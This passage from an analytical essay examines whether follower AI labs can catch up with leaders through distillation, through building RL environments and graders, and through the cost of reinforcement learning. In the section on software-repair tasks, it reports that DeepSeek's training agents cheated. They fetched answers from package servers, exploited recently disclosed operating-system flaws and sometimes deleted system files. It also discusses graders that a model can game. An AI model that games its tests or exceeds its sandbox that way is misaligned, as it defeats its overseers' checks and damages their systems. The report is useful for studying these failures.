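The third and fourth rows test the theory fairly directly. In both, the student writes a turn and the teacher scores it. The main difference is whether the teacher or the student wrote the preceding turns, and results were 4.0, 1.2 and 3.2 points higher when the student did.

Hou and colleagues' own method mostly uses stored teacher runs, which take less compute, but lets the student start one run in ten before the teacher takes over. It then trains only on the 40% of turns that look most useful once the outcome is known, and drops the teacher's scores where its confidence appears low. Low confidence was more common just after the teacher took over from the student. Even a good teacher's guidance becomes less reliable in situations that its own actions would not have led to. *TurnOPD* (2026) cites other research that found token-by-token scoring unreliable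 over long runs.

Distillation can also damage an agent. In *Keep Policy Gradient in Charge* (2026), a model learned airline customer service from a copy of itself that had extra information. It succeeded on 31.7% of tasks, compared with 58.3% after ordinary RL, because it stopped using tools it had known how to use.

Step 2 is the obstacle for a follower, because closed APIs don't score text that a student wrote. In principle, a follower could estimate the scores by asking the teacher to continue from each point many times and counting the results. With 100 samples at each of 20,000 tokens, a single run would take 2 million requests. In the table, scoring the student's own runs beat SFT by 1.0 to 3.0 points, and Hou and colleagues' full method beat it by 3.5 to 5.4, which suggests how much a follower would lose without the scores. That loss would be a real handicap, but the follower could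 still make progress.

### Letting the teacher take over

A closed model can still correct a student in words or by example. Lauffer and colleagues did so using only the ordinary output of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They let a student start working on a software fault, then handed the task to Claude after a random number of turns, up to 30, without telling it that another model had done the earlier work. In one run, the student failed to find the fault in 29 turns, and Claude then found it, wrote a repair and tested it. They trained the student only on Claude's part of the runs that passed the tests.

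The student was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already trained on 2,000 complete Claude runs:

| Further training | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete Claude runs | 36.0% |
| 961 complete runs and 961 takeovers | 39.0% |
| 2,000 complete runs and 961 takeovers | 40.0% |

Takeovers were more useful for training than complete runs, since the score in the third row is higher than in the second despite a third fewer examples. But when the training included the student's own turns as well as Claude's, the score was 31.8% and almost the whole gain disappeared.

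It is less clear that the student learned to recover. Lauffer and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the failed runs by cause. About 12% of failed runs ended with the student stuck in a loop before the extra training, compared with about 10% after training with takeovers and about 9% after training on complete runs alone. If takeovers had taught recovery in particular, loops should have been rarer than after training on complete runs alone. The student may instead have learned better ways to finish a task from an awkward starting point.

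Asking the teacher for criticism requires less from it than having it finish the task, and Hou and colleagues' results suggest this could help with long runs. Choosing which turns to train on raised their student's score from 53.7% to 57.3%, and a model can make that choice in a written answer. A separate model chose equally well, so a follower wouldn't need a leading model for this step. But their student then learned from the teacher's probabilities on the chosen turns, and nobody has shown the same gain with text alone.

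### Copying a closed agent's actions

*CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) comes closest to a follower's real position. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the study used only what its API returns to any customer. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 32 billion parameters that could already reason but made poor agents.

They kept only the actions from Luna's runs and trained each student to produce them after an empty space where its reasoning would normally go. To keep the student from forgetting how to reason, they mixed in some of its own earlier answers on other subjects and penalised it for drifting from those answers. When they let the student reason again at test time, it reasoned in its own words and acted more like Luna. A second version added Luna's reasoning summaries after the empty space.

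In AppWorld, one of the tests, an agent does errands through everyday apps. Kopiczko and colleagues trained on just 270 runs for AppWorld, three for each of 90 tasks, and on 2,970 successful runs for SWE-bench Verified.

| Student and test | Before | Actions only | Actions and summaries | Luna itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, AppWorld | 7.3% | 35.1% | 48.2% | 89.3% |
| 32B, AppWorld | 11.5% | 44.4% | 59.1% | 89.3% |
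| 4B, SWE-bench | 2.7% | 18.0% | 27.8% | 88.2% |
| 32B, SWE-bench | 5.8% | 27.8% | 35.2% | 88.2% |

These gains are large even though the teacher's reasoning stayed hidden throughout. To find out what full reasoning adds, Kopiczko and colleagues repeated the experiment with an open teacher, Qwen3.6-27B. Full reasoning beat actions alone by 11 and 7 points in two of four comparisons, and made little difference in the other two. Actions with summaries did at least as well as full reasoning in all four.

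This looks very different from Zhang and colleagues' results on single questions, where a student trained on answers and summaries got worse and learned to answer without reasoning. The agent recipe was designed to leave the student's own reasoning intact, and each action came with a record of what the agent had just seen. In another test, the open teacher explained each action afterwards, seeing only the task, the latest tool result and the action. Training on these explanations still raised the 4-billion-parameter student to 29.0% on AppWorld, about the same as training on full reasoning (29.2%).

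It also bears on Anthropic's defence for agents, which replaces the text between tool calls with shorter paraphrases. Short summaries of reasoning are what helped these students most. Anthropic found that its defences clearly reduced students' gains, but it fine-tuned base models, which had no existing reasoning style to use instead. A follower that starts from a decent reasoning model should lose less.

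But the recipe is fragile. When Kopiczko and colleagues left Luna's visible comments in the training text, the 4-billion-parameter student trained without summaries scored 5.6% instead of 35.1%, lower than before training. The students also remain far behind Luna, especially in reliability. AppWorld groups its tasks in threes, and the better-trained small student completed all three in 31.0% of groups, compared with 82.1% for Luna.

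### More runs and longer runs

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) show in *OpenThoughts-Agent* how far SFT alone can go with more data. They trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 runs by GLM-4.7, an open model. Qwen's score rose from 29.1% to 54.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 7.5% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It averaged 44.8% over seven tests, while two models that other groups trained from the same base by RL alone averaged about 27%. Those two models were trained on only 4,500 tasks each, so the comparison isn't between equal amounts of training.

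Like Yang and colleagues, they found that the strongest agent was the weakest teacher. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex performed best of their five candidates, but its 8-billion-parameter student averaged 11.9% on three tests, compared with 18.2% for GLM-4.7's student. OpenAI hides its model's reasoning, which may account for part of the difference. But stronger agents aren't always worse teachers. With the same number of AppWorld runs, Luna produced better students than the weaker Qwen3.6-27B did.

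None of these experiments reports students' success by task length, so the evidence on length is indirect. Raoof and colleagues got better students by discarding runs of fewer than five turns, even when they held total text constant. But Yang and colleagues found that, among DeepSeek's successful runs on the same hard tasks, training on the shortest produced slightly better students than training on the longest. The two findings are compatible if very short runs leave out checks and very long ones include steps that don't advance the task. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) similarly concludes that training on a well-chosen subset of long runs produces a more reliable agent than training on all of them.

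The students' own runs suggest that imitation works less well as tasks get longer. On SWE-bench Verified, Luna took about 17 turns per task, while its 4-billion-parameter student took 28 and ran out of space for text in more than a third of its attempts. A student that needs more steps than its teacher has more chances to go wrong. Compounding errors should matter most in work that takes an agent many hours, and these tasks are short by comparison, at tens of turns.

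### Reinforcement learning after imitation

RL offers a follower another way to teach recovery, since the student practises in situations that it creates itself. It doesn't need the teacher's probabilities, but it does need some successes to start from. Raoof and colleagues measured both parts with 8-billion-parameter agents, averaging over three tests:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None further (Qwen3-8B) | 2.7% |
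| RL alone | 3.6% |
| SFT on 10,000 teacher runs | 15.1% |
| The same SFT, then RL | 21.7% |

RL achieved almost nothing without imitation but added 6.6 points after it. On the wider set of seven tests, the agent trained with both imitation and RL averaged 27.9%, about the same as one trained on 100,000 teacher runs without RL (27.4%). A follower could thus replace much of the teacher's data with its own practice. *Marathoner* (2026) also uses imitation before RL, for very long tasks. Its SFT stage trains on runs by the Chinese model Kimi K3, in sequences of up to 256,000 tokens.

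This supports the view that a teacher's outputs mainly get RL started. That start matters far more for agents than it did for the Qwen models in Javaheri and colleagues' mathematics experiments, because those models already solved many of the problems, while an untrained agent almost never finishes a task.

But the 21.7% came from the best of eight sets of practice tasks, and Raoof and colleagues chose that set using the same three tests. With the other seven sets, the agent ended between 14.1% and 17.4%. Repeated runs can differ by 2 points, so most of those sets added little or nothing to the 15.1% it had after SFT. The best set consisted of short programming puzzles, each with automatic tests, and a follower that had only the teacher's runs could not have known that this set would work best.

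## Tasks, environments and graders, which outputs do not contain

A student model trained on a leader's runs learns a skill the leader has already trained. To train the next skill, a developer needs tasks of the right difficulty, environments where its model can attempt them, and graders. The leader can reuse its environments whenever it has a better base model. A follower without its own environments has to wait for the leader's next model and distill that one too.

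### What one software-repair task needs

Suppose a hotel's booking program charges for one night too many whenever a stay runs past the end of a month. A programmer has since fixed the fault, and an AI developer wants to turn that repair into a training task. It needs:

1. the program as it was just before the repair, with the library versions it used then;
2. a description of the fault that asks for everything the grader will check;
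3. tools, such as a command line and a file editor;
4. tests that fail because of the fault, to show whether a new repair works, and tests that already pass, to show whether it breaks anything else;
5. the programmer's own repair, as proof that the task has a solution;
6. barriers that keep the model from finding that repair or tampering with the tests.

All these parts have to agree with each other, which makes such tasks expensive to write by hand. *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, gives a minimum condition that applies here as well:

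$$R(E_0)=0,\qquad R(E^*)=1$$

R is the grader's score, E₀ is the starting state and E* is the state after the reference solution. The grader must fail the faulty program and pass the programmer's repair. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used a similar rule for software faults, accepting an environment only if the real repair made at least one failing test pass and caused no passing test to fail.

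A grader can meet this condition and still be wrong. If the tests cover only stays that run from January into February, a model can subtract a night from those bookings, pass every test and leave the fault in place for the rest of the year. *UI-Mate* therefore checks separately whether the grader tests what the instruction requires. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek has several agents attempt each new coding task, then has another agent inspect the task and the attempts for factual errors, tests that don't match the description and ways to cheat.

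Cheating is hard to rule out because the agent can often reach the answer. The repair may be in the program's saved history or in a newer version that anyone can download. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) forbids placing the solution or the hidden tests anywhere the agent can see them. DeepSeek reports that its agents still found answers on servers that distribute software packages, exploited recently disclosed flaws in the operating system, and in some cases deleted system files. It now restricts what each agent can access, and counts an attempt as failed if the agent crashes its environment.

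### What a transcript leaves out

Suppose a leader's agent repairs the booking program and a follower obtains the log. The log doesn't contain the files the agent never opened, so it can't show what another agent would find in them. RL needs an environment that can respond to whatever a model tries, but a log records only one series of attempts and responses.

The log also lacks the hidden tests. The agent may have run its own tests, but those may cover only the one booking in the complaint. If the agent didn't try to cheat, the log also contains no evidence of which barriers against cheating the environment needs.

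How much a follower has to build depends on where it got the log. A follower that ran the leader's agent on its own copy of the program already has the starting state and the tools, and mainly needs a grader. If it bought logs of other people's sessions, it also has to rebuild the program. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company Xiaomi tried this by using Claude to reconstruct developers' environments from transcripts of their work.

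DeepSeek openly uses logs of coding sessions to build environments. It collects the logs from employees and outside partners, keeps those with very complex tasks or poor results, and has agents convert them. Transcripts can therefore help a follower build environments, though the follower still has to supply the tests and the barriers.

Even a complete set of the leader's environments might not suit a follower, because the hardest tasks may be so far beyond the follower's model that every attempt fails. For V3.2, DeepSeek kept general-purpose tasks only if the model solved them at least once in 100 attempts. A task that the model solves 1% of the time has a 63% chance of passing that filter, while one it solves 0.1% of the time has about a 10% chance. Environments also stop being useful once the model learns to solve their tasks every time, so the leader has to keep building new ones too.

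### What followers have built themselves

DeepSeek gives unusually precise counts for V3.2, which it released in late 2025:

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Environment | Source of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Generated |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real | Existing material |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | Existing material |
| General tasks with tools | 4,417 | Generated | Generated |

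The tasks total about 85,000. For the software repair tasks, DeepSeek collected millions of bug reports and matching repairs from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and filtered them heavily. For the search tasks, an agent picked an obscure subject, explored it on the web and wrote a question with an answer. Other agents then tried to answer the question. DeepSeek kept the question only if the original answer proved correct and all the others proved wrong, which removed questions that were too easy.

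The general tasks come from 1,827 environments that an agent built almost entirely by itself. One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. The spending limits for the second day depend on the price of that day's hotel. To build such an environment, the agent:

1. gathers data on hotels, restaurants and attractions and stores it in a database;
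2. writes tools that look things up in the database;
3. proposes a simple task, with one program that solves it and another that checks a solution;
4. revises the programs until the solution passes the check;
5. makes the task harder and updates both programs, adding tools if necessary.

The solving program can't read the database directly, so its success proves that an agent can do the task using only the tools. A plan that meets all the conditions is hard to find but easy to check. Much of the work in designing an environment is finding tasks like this, because a model can build a grader for them even when it can't yet solve them reliably.

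According to *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu built more than 10,000 environments from real software faults in nine programming languages, along with thousands of command-line tasks for agents. A coding agent wrote some of these tasks from web pages about programming and ran an automatic check on each one until it passed.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi generated thousands of environments for office and other professional work. One agent plans the files, databases and software for an imaginary workplace, and another checks that names, figures and dates agree across them. Moonshot AI had already generated tools and tasks on a large scale for *Kimi K2* (2025) and used them to produce demonstrations of tool use.

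DeepSeek also reports how many sandboxes (isolated computers for agents) it can run at once. One cluster ran hundreds of thousands for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and training V4.1 used millions. These figures measure computing capacity, not the number of different tasks DeepSeek has, because each attempt at a task needs its own sandbox. For example, sixteen simultaneous attempts at each of 10,000 tasks would need 160,000 sandboxes.

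For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek used standard training methods and put its effort into tasks and environments, which it credits with "essentially all of the observed gains" at that stage. If DeepSeek is right, this supports the argument that RL depends on things a leader's outputs don't show. But it weakens the argument's next premise, that followers can't cheaply supply what is missing, because DeepSeek is a follower and has automated much of the work.

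Counting environments isn't enough to tell how close followers are to leaders. A model trained on ten thousand environments with careless tests may mostly learn to pass the tests rather than do the tasks, and many variations on one task add less than a few new kinds of work do.

### Public and commercial supply

Smaller developers can't simply reuse the environments DeepSeek built for V3.2. According to *Agent World Model* (2026), DeepSeek released neither the environments nor the software that generates them, and researchers at Alibaba, which develops Qwen, also kept theirs private. *Agent World Model* offers an open alternative, with software that generated 1,000 environments for tasks such as shopping, travel and finance.

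Researchers have found many ways to generate more tasks and environments. *Agent-World* (2026) starts from published descriptions of real software tools and fills those tools' databases with material from the web. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one project that assembled environments from 30,000 software interfaces and another in which agents break working systems to create repair tasks. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues released a 106-billion-parameter model and the full infrastructure they used to train it with RL. A new follower can therefore start with some of the training infrastructure as well as the tasks.

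The largest of these efforts, WorkForge, has 16,700 environments across 40 professional fields. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) reports that training on them raised a Qwen base model's scores by 28.1 and 16.3 points on two tests of professional work. The model had only been pretrained, so other training in instruction following and tool use might have produced part of this gain. A follower's existing model would probably gain less.

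Followers can also buy environments, and Lambert had heard that Chinese developers were beginning to do so by July 2026. Developers can already produce ordinary software tasks by the thousand, so buying makes most sense where they can't generate a good grader themselves.

### The teacher as task writer and grader

A follower can ask the teacher model to help build new training environments, even though the teacher's answers don't contain the leader's own. A capable model can write a task with a reference solution and tests, or a rubric for grading answers that no program can check.

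Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that Chinese developers had collected Claude's answers to train on and had also tried to use Claude to generate the tens of thousands of distinct tasks that RL requires. It said DeepSeek had also used Claude for rubric-based grading, which supplied rewards for RL.

In September, Anthropic made the broader allegations that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its RL environments, and that Zhipu used it to write tasks, solutions and tests, and to judge other models' outputs. In one campaign, Zhipu allegedly created hacking challenges from public records of software vulnerabilities, had another American developer's leading model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions.

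These are one company's allegations about its competitors. Anthropic said in February that it traced the accounts through network addresses, information attached to requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this. The accused companies' technical reports mostly credit their own models. DeepSeek says V3.2 powered the agents that set up its software environments and wrote its search questions. For V4, it says the model in training is also the grader, and learns to grade through RL with only a small number of human judgements. *Kimi K2* likewise describes a model that learns from evaluating its own outputs. These reports don't refute Anthropic's allegations, since a developer could use its own model for most of the work and Claude for the rest.

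Lambert objects to the cost of such grading and also calls it messy. He thinks DeepSeek probably used its few samples only to start off an internal model or run a small experiment. The small number of exchanges supports his view. In February, Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek for all purposes, less than 3% of the roughly 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's training run.

Grading errors matter most on hard tasks. Suppose a grader gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time and the model solves a task in 1% of its attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, the grader passes 9 of the 10 correct ones and 99 of the 990 wrong ones, so about eleven in twelve of the attempts it rewards are wrong. If the model solved the task half the time, only one in ten would be wrong.

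A stronger teacher might make fewer grading mistakes, but it would have to be far more accurate to be useful on the hardest tasks. With an error rate of 1%, half the rewards in the example would still go to wrong attempts. *GLM-5* reports that graders built from language models are harder to fool than simpler learned scorers but give less consistent scores. Zhipu therefore uses both, along with fixed rules.

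Lambert's objection on cost applies much less to building environments, because a developer builds each one once and uses it many times. Suppose a follower builds 10,000 environments and sends the teacher 50 requests for each, or 500,000 in total. If it then trains on every environment ten times, with 16 attempts each time, it has 1.6 million attempts to grade. If it used the teacher as the grader, it would have to pay for all of them, and again for every later training run. It would be cheaper to have the teacher write the tests or the rubric once and let a program or the follower's own model apply them.

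Lambert thinks the hardest prompts to get are those with carefully designed environments for later RL, so assistance with writing tasks and tests could help a follower more than assistance with grading. The allegations about Alibaba and Zhipu may therefore matter more than the one about DeepSeek's rubrics, although they don't show how much of either company's environments came from Claude.

If DeepSeek's account of V3.2 is accurate, a follower doesn't need a teacher's help for ordinary software and search tasks. A late-2025 open model could already set up tens of thousands of software-repair environments. A stronger teacher should help more in subjects where the follower's model can't tell good tasks from bad ones or correct solutions from incorrect ones.

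### Tasks that resist rebuilding

Software is an easy field for a lab trying to catch up because GitHub has millions of bugs with their fixes, and often with tests. Most other kinds of work have no comparable public source of tasks.

It is harder to build graders for *tasks that only experts can grade*. A program can check a hotel bill, but a physicist may need hours to find the mistake in a long derivation. WorkForge's graders mainly check the finished product, and experts have had limited input on whether the grading standards are right, so the graders could reward a report that looks complete but rests on a poor method.

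*Micius-Flash* (2026) shows how a developer can produce many tasks without having experts write each one. Experts reviewed realistic work scenarios from the semiconductor industry, and an automated system turned those scenarios into environments and tasks. However, an error the experts miss in a scenario can spread to all the environments and tasks built from it.

Test results from another open model fit the idea that expert fields are harder for followers. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that its 375-billion-parameter model beat two OpenAI models on a banking test for agents, but that closed models scored substantially higher on the physics test CritPt. It describes expert-level science as the main remaining gap. A shortage of expert-graded tasks could be one cause. Weaker initial training could be another, since the model also did worse than closed models on a test of factual knowledge, which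 depends heavily on that training. The barrier isn't absolute, though, since Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored far above other open models on CritPt.

*Private data* also makes realistic environments hard to build. An agent that handles insurance claims needs to practise on realistic claims, and insurers don't publish theirs. WorkForge depends on documents and descriptions of work that its developers can access, so its environments are less realistic in confidential fields. To work around this, DeepSeek studies how its employees and partners use its models, then builds imitations of the business software that they connect to. An imitation can accept the same inputs and return the same kinds of output as the real system, but it is less likely to reproduce the missing forms, contradictory records and local exceptions that make real claims difficult.

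A leader with more business customers has an advantage here if those customers let it learn from their work. A follower can't get this advantage by querying the leader's model, though stolen or resold customer transcripts might reveal part of it. The follower can also find its own customers, and in China it may have better access to local companies than an American leader does.

*Slow results* are difficult for everyone. A model might propose a new material that takes weeks to make and test, or a sales plan whose success is clear only after a year. DeepSeek's RL run on Qwen2.5-32B had more than 10,000 steps, and would have taken over 27 years if each step had to wait a day for its results. Developers can shorten the wait with simulations, but the model then learns what works in the simulation, even where the simulation is wrong.

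A leading AI developer can't get results from real-world tests any faster than a follower can, so these results protect its lead only if it started collecting them earlier or has partners that keep good records. Past results can also mislead a model in training, because they cover only the materials and plans that people chose to try. If the model proposes something new, someone still has to test it.

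## Whether reinforcement learning is cheap once the recipe is known

A follower that has tasks and graders still has to pay for the training. People who doubt that RL protects the leaders argue that this training costs little once somebody has shown how to do it. They say a leader spends most of its money finding out that RL works and developing the recipe. A follower can learn both from papers, announcements and small trials, then run RL on its own model without using the leader's outputs.

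Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A follower that could skip all of that would pay a tenth as much. In practice it would skip less, because it needs its own synthetic data and has to test the method on its own base model. The estimate also covers every kind of training, so the share spent on exploration could be larger or smaller for RL alone.

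### How quickly others followed o1

OpenAI had worked on the methods behind o1 for years before it announced the model in September 2024. Less than three months later, Alibaba released its own reasoning model, QwQ, a week after DeepSeek released a preview of R1, according to an Economist article carried by Mint. Google, which had far more computing power than either company, followed in December. Both Chinese companies were under American export controls on chips, so a lack of chips probably wasn't what had held everyone back. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that winter that it is "(relatively) easy to copy something that you know works".

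The Am I Stronger Yet? blog post *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* guesses that DeepSeek began serious work on R1 only after OpenAI announced o1, which would have given it at most four months. It cites the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's estimate that turning DeepSeek's V3 model into R1 cost a few million dollars, possibly as much as $10 million, and guesses that OpenAI spent at least ten times as much on o1. Neither company has confirmed these figures.

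However, DeepSeek had published its RL algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1. It may have learned from o1 mainly that large-scale RL was worth paying for. OpenAI also alleges that DeepSeek extracted hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models. If so, R1 doesn't clearly show that a follower can repeat RL without the leader's outputs, although R1-Zero needed no example solutions.

The followers were also catching up with o1, OpenAI's first attempt at a reasoning model. OpenAI announced an update, o3, a few days after Google's reasoning model came out.

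### The method DeepSeek published

DeepSeek's algorithm is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). It follows the cycle of attempts, scores and adjustments described earlier, with two refinements. One is to divide each attempt's distance from the group's average score by the spread of the scores. For attempt i with score r_i,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. If three of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so right attempts get +1.29 and wrong ones −0.77. If only one of the eight is right, that attempt gets +2.65 and the others −0.38. A rare success therefore has a stronger effect on the model than a common one.

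The other refinement limits how far the model can move on the strength of one batch of attempts. Let ρ be the model's current probability for a token divided by its probability when it wrote the attempt. Training maximises the average over all tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest limit. Suppose the model gave a token in a right attempt a probability of 20%. Training gains from raising it to 24%, where ρ is 1.2, but nothing from going further.

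GRPO also takes less compute to run than its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Raschka explains in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* that PPO trains a separate "critic" model to predict the score of an unfinished answer, and the critic is typically as large as the model in training. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. DeepSeek also graded mathematics and code with simple programs, so it didn't need a model to score those answers either. Anyone with a base model and a set of problems with known answers could copy this setup.

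### What DeepSeek spent on R1

*DeepSeek-R1*, which Nature published in 2025, gives the number of chips and the time for each stage. Multiplying them gives GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour:

| Stage | Chips | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL for R1-Zero | 512 | about 198 hours | about 101,000 |
| Training of R1 | 512 | about 80 hours | about 41,000 |
| Producing SFT data | – | – | 5,000 |

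The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours. At a rental price of $2 for each, it would cost about $295,000.

That price covers only the final runs. It excludes salaries, the base model V3, which took almost 3 million GPU-hours, and the trials that DeepSeek first ran on a 30-billion-parameter model with older chips. If Mowshowitz's estimate is roughly right, the final runs made up at most a tenth of the development cost. So DeepSeek, too, seems to have spent most of its money finding out what worked, even though o1 had already shown that some method would work.

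Smaller projects have spent far less. Raschka describes one that ran RL on DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled student with 7,000 examples, on a $42 budget. The resulting model beat an early version of o1 on AIME 2024. But the student had already learned a great deal from R1, and another team warned that gains of this kind aren't always statistically significant.

### What later recipes added

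Copying R1's method would not get a follower to the scale that leaders have since reached. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek's recipe on an 8-billion-parameter model, and training became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. The model's attempts grew longer, and more of them hit the length limit before reaching an answer. The team, from Meta and several universities, found that training usually broke down once the limit cut off 10% to 15% of attempts.

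Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing design choices and combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL, which stayed stable for 100,000 GPU-hours. One of the most useful changes corrects a small numerical error. The software that writes the attempts and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts ρ. When the researchers had both programs do the model's final calculation with more precise numbers, the highest success rate they projected for long training rose from 52% to 61%. A developer that has read the paper can make this change in an afternoon, instead of possibly spending months looking for the cause of its poor results.

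This strongly supports the claim that finding a recipe takes more compute than using it, since a typical run with the finished recipe took 16,000 GPU-hours, 4% of the total for the whole study. A follower also doesn't need every detail. When the researchers removed one ingredient of ScaleRL at a time, including the more precise numbers, the projected maximum barely changed, though training often became less efficient.

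But the leading developers don't publish their full recipes, and a recipe tuned on one model may behave differently on another. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with the same algorithm on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming, but not all of its other results. A follower therefore has to run some of its own trials, and it can't assume that RL in one field will improve results in others.

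### Merging a developer's own specialists

Many developers now deal with that problem by running RL separately for each field and merging the results, a technique called *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*. The procedure goes like this:

1. The developer makes several copies of one general model.
2. It trains each copy for one field, such as mathematics or customer service, usually with SFT and then RL.
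3. A student model, often the same general model, attempts tasks from all the fields.
4. The program sends each attempt to the specialist in that field, which acts as the teacher in ordinary on-policy distillation.

*Branch and Consolidate* (2026) specifies that the specialists share the student's architecture and token vocabulary. It also measures how often the student and a specialist favour the same next tokens. When they rarely do, the student has trouble using the specialist's corrections.

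This technique for organising RL across a whole model spread between developers within a year, without anyone needing a rival's outputs. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (July 2026) cites 2026 papers by DeepSeek, NVIDIA and Xiaomi and describes using a variant to merge twelve specialists into a 250-billion-parameter model. *Motif 3* (August 2026) describes merging seven specialists, six of them trained with GRPO. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes merging two, one for reasoning and agentic work and one for conversation and safety.

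Merging takes much less work than RL because Motif's student makes one attempt at each problem, where GRPO might need 16, and no grader has to run. Separate teams can also train specialists in parallel, and a failed run spoils only one of them. Even simpler methods may work. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study by Xie and colleagues in which well-tuned distillation on fixed text did as well, and just combining the specialists' weights recovered most of the gain.

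Training the specialists still costs as much as before, however, because twelve specialists need twelve RL runs. Merging mostly preserves what those runs achieved. In an experiment on four reasoning tasks with a 4-billion-parameter model, *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) found that a merged student quickly came close to the specialists' average and then stopped improving. A method that also kept using the graders' scores ended 14 points above that average. The developers of Solar Open 2 left the scores out because they only needed the student to match its teachers.

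### Why RL was cheap in early 2025

R1's low cost may be due more to its timing than to the nature of RL. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in January 2025, days after R1 came out. He wrote that because this type of RL was new, "the amount being spent on the second, RL stage is small for all players", as quoted in the newsletter Signal to Noise. On this view, DeepSeek caught up quickly because OpenAI had not yet got far with this type of RL, and followers would have to spend heavily once the leaders did.

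Amodei's company benefits if investors believe its lead will last, but DeepSeek's own numbers support him. Khatri and colleagues calculate that the RL for R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute as V3's initial training. Ten times as much RL would have used a little over a third as much compute as the initial training, which a well-funded developer could easily afford. A hundred times as much RL would have used nearly four times as much compute as the initial training.

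Leading developers did scale up RL. Khatri and colleagues report that RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and rose by a similar factor between two generations of xAI's Grok models. By October 2026, American developers were using more than half of their computing resources for techniques related to RL, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times. Total computing budgets also grew over that period, so the compute used for RL must have grown more than tenfold. The article gives no source for these shares, and no leading developer is known to have published its own, so they are best taken as a sign of the direction of change.

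Other figures are consistent with this but measure different things. Signal to Noise put post-training at 80% of training compute in early 2026, but post-training includes SFT as well as RL. Scale AI, which supplies training data to Meta and Google DeepMind, told Kantrowitz (2026) that more than half of its training work involved RL. That figure measures what its customers order, not how much of their compute goes to RL.

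Followers are also devoting a larger share of their training budgets to post-training. In late 2025, DeepSeek put its post-training budget for V3.2 at more than 10% of the cost of initial training. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes coding tools, said its Composer 1.5 model used more compute for RL than went into its base model, after a twentyfold increase in RL on the same base. A company without a leader's resources can therefore run RL-heavy training. But a large share of a small budget can still be a small amount, and followers fall behind if their absolute spending on RL grows more slowly than the leaders'.

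### What ten times more compute buys

How much it hurts a follower to have less compute depends on how the gains from RL grow. Khatri and colleagues found that an S-shaped curve fits them well:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

C is the compute spent on RL, and R(C) is the model's average success rate on problems held back from training. R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

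For an 8-billion-parameter model that could write about 14,000 tokens per attempt, they estimated a ceiling of 61.0%, a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours and a B of 1.92. When they allowed about 32,000 tokens, the ceiling rose to 64.5% and the midpoint to 11,272 GPU-hours, while B hardly changed. Putting those values into the formula gives the share of the possible gain that each amount of compute achieves:

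| Compute for RL | 14,000-token attempts | 32,000-token attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 GPU-hours | 27% | 2% |
| 15,000 GPU-hours | 97% | 63% |
| 150,000 GPU-hours | almost 100% | 99% |

With the shorter attempts, the first tenfold increase in compute adds 70% of the total gain possible from RL. The second adds about 3%, compared with 36% for the longer attempts. The bottom row is an extrapolation, since the longest run in the study took 100,000 GPU-hours.

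A leader that keeps training the same model on the same kind of problem will therefore soon run out of gains, and a follower with a tenth of the compute will almost catch up. To stay ahead, the leader has to raise the ceiling, either by allowing longer attempts or by using a larger model. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model in the study, had an estimated ceiling of 71.0% and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. A follower with a weaker base model may need more RL to reach a given score, and may never reach the highest scores.

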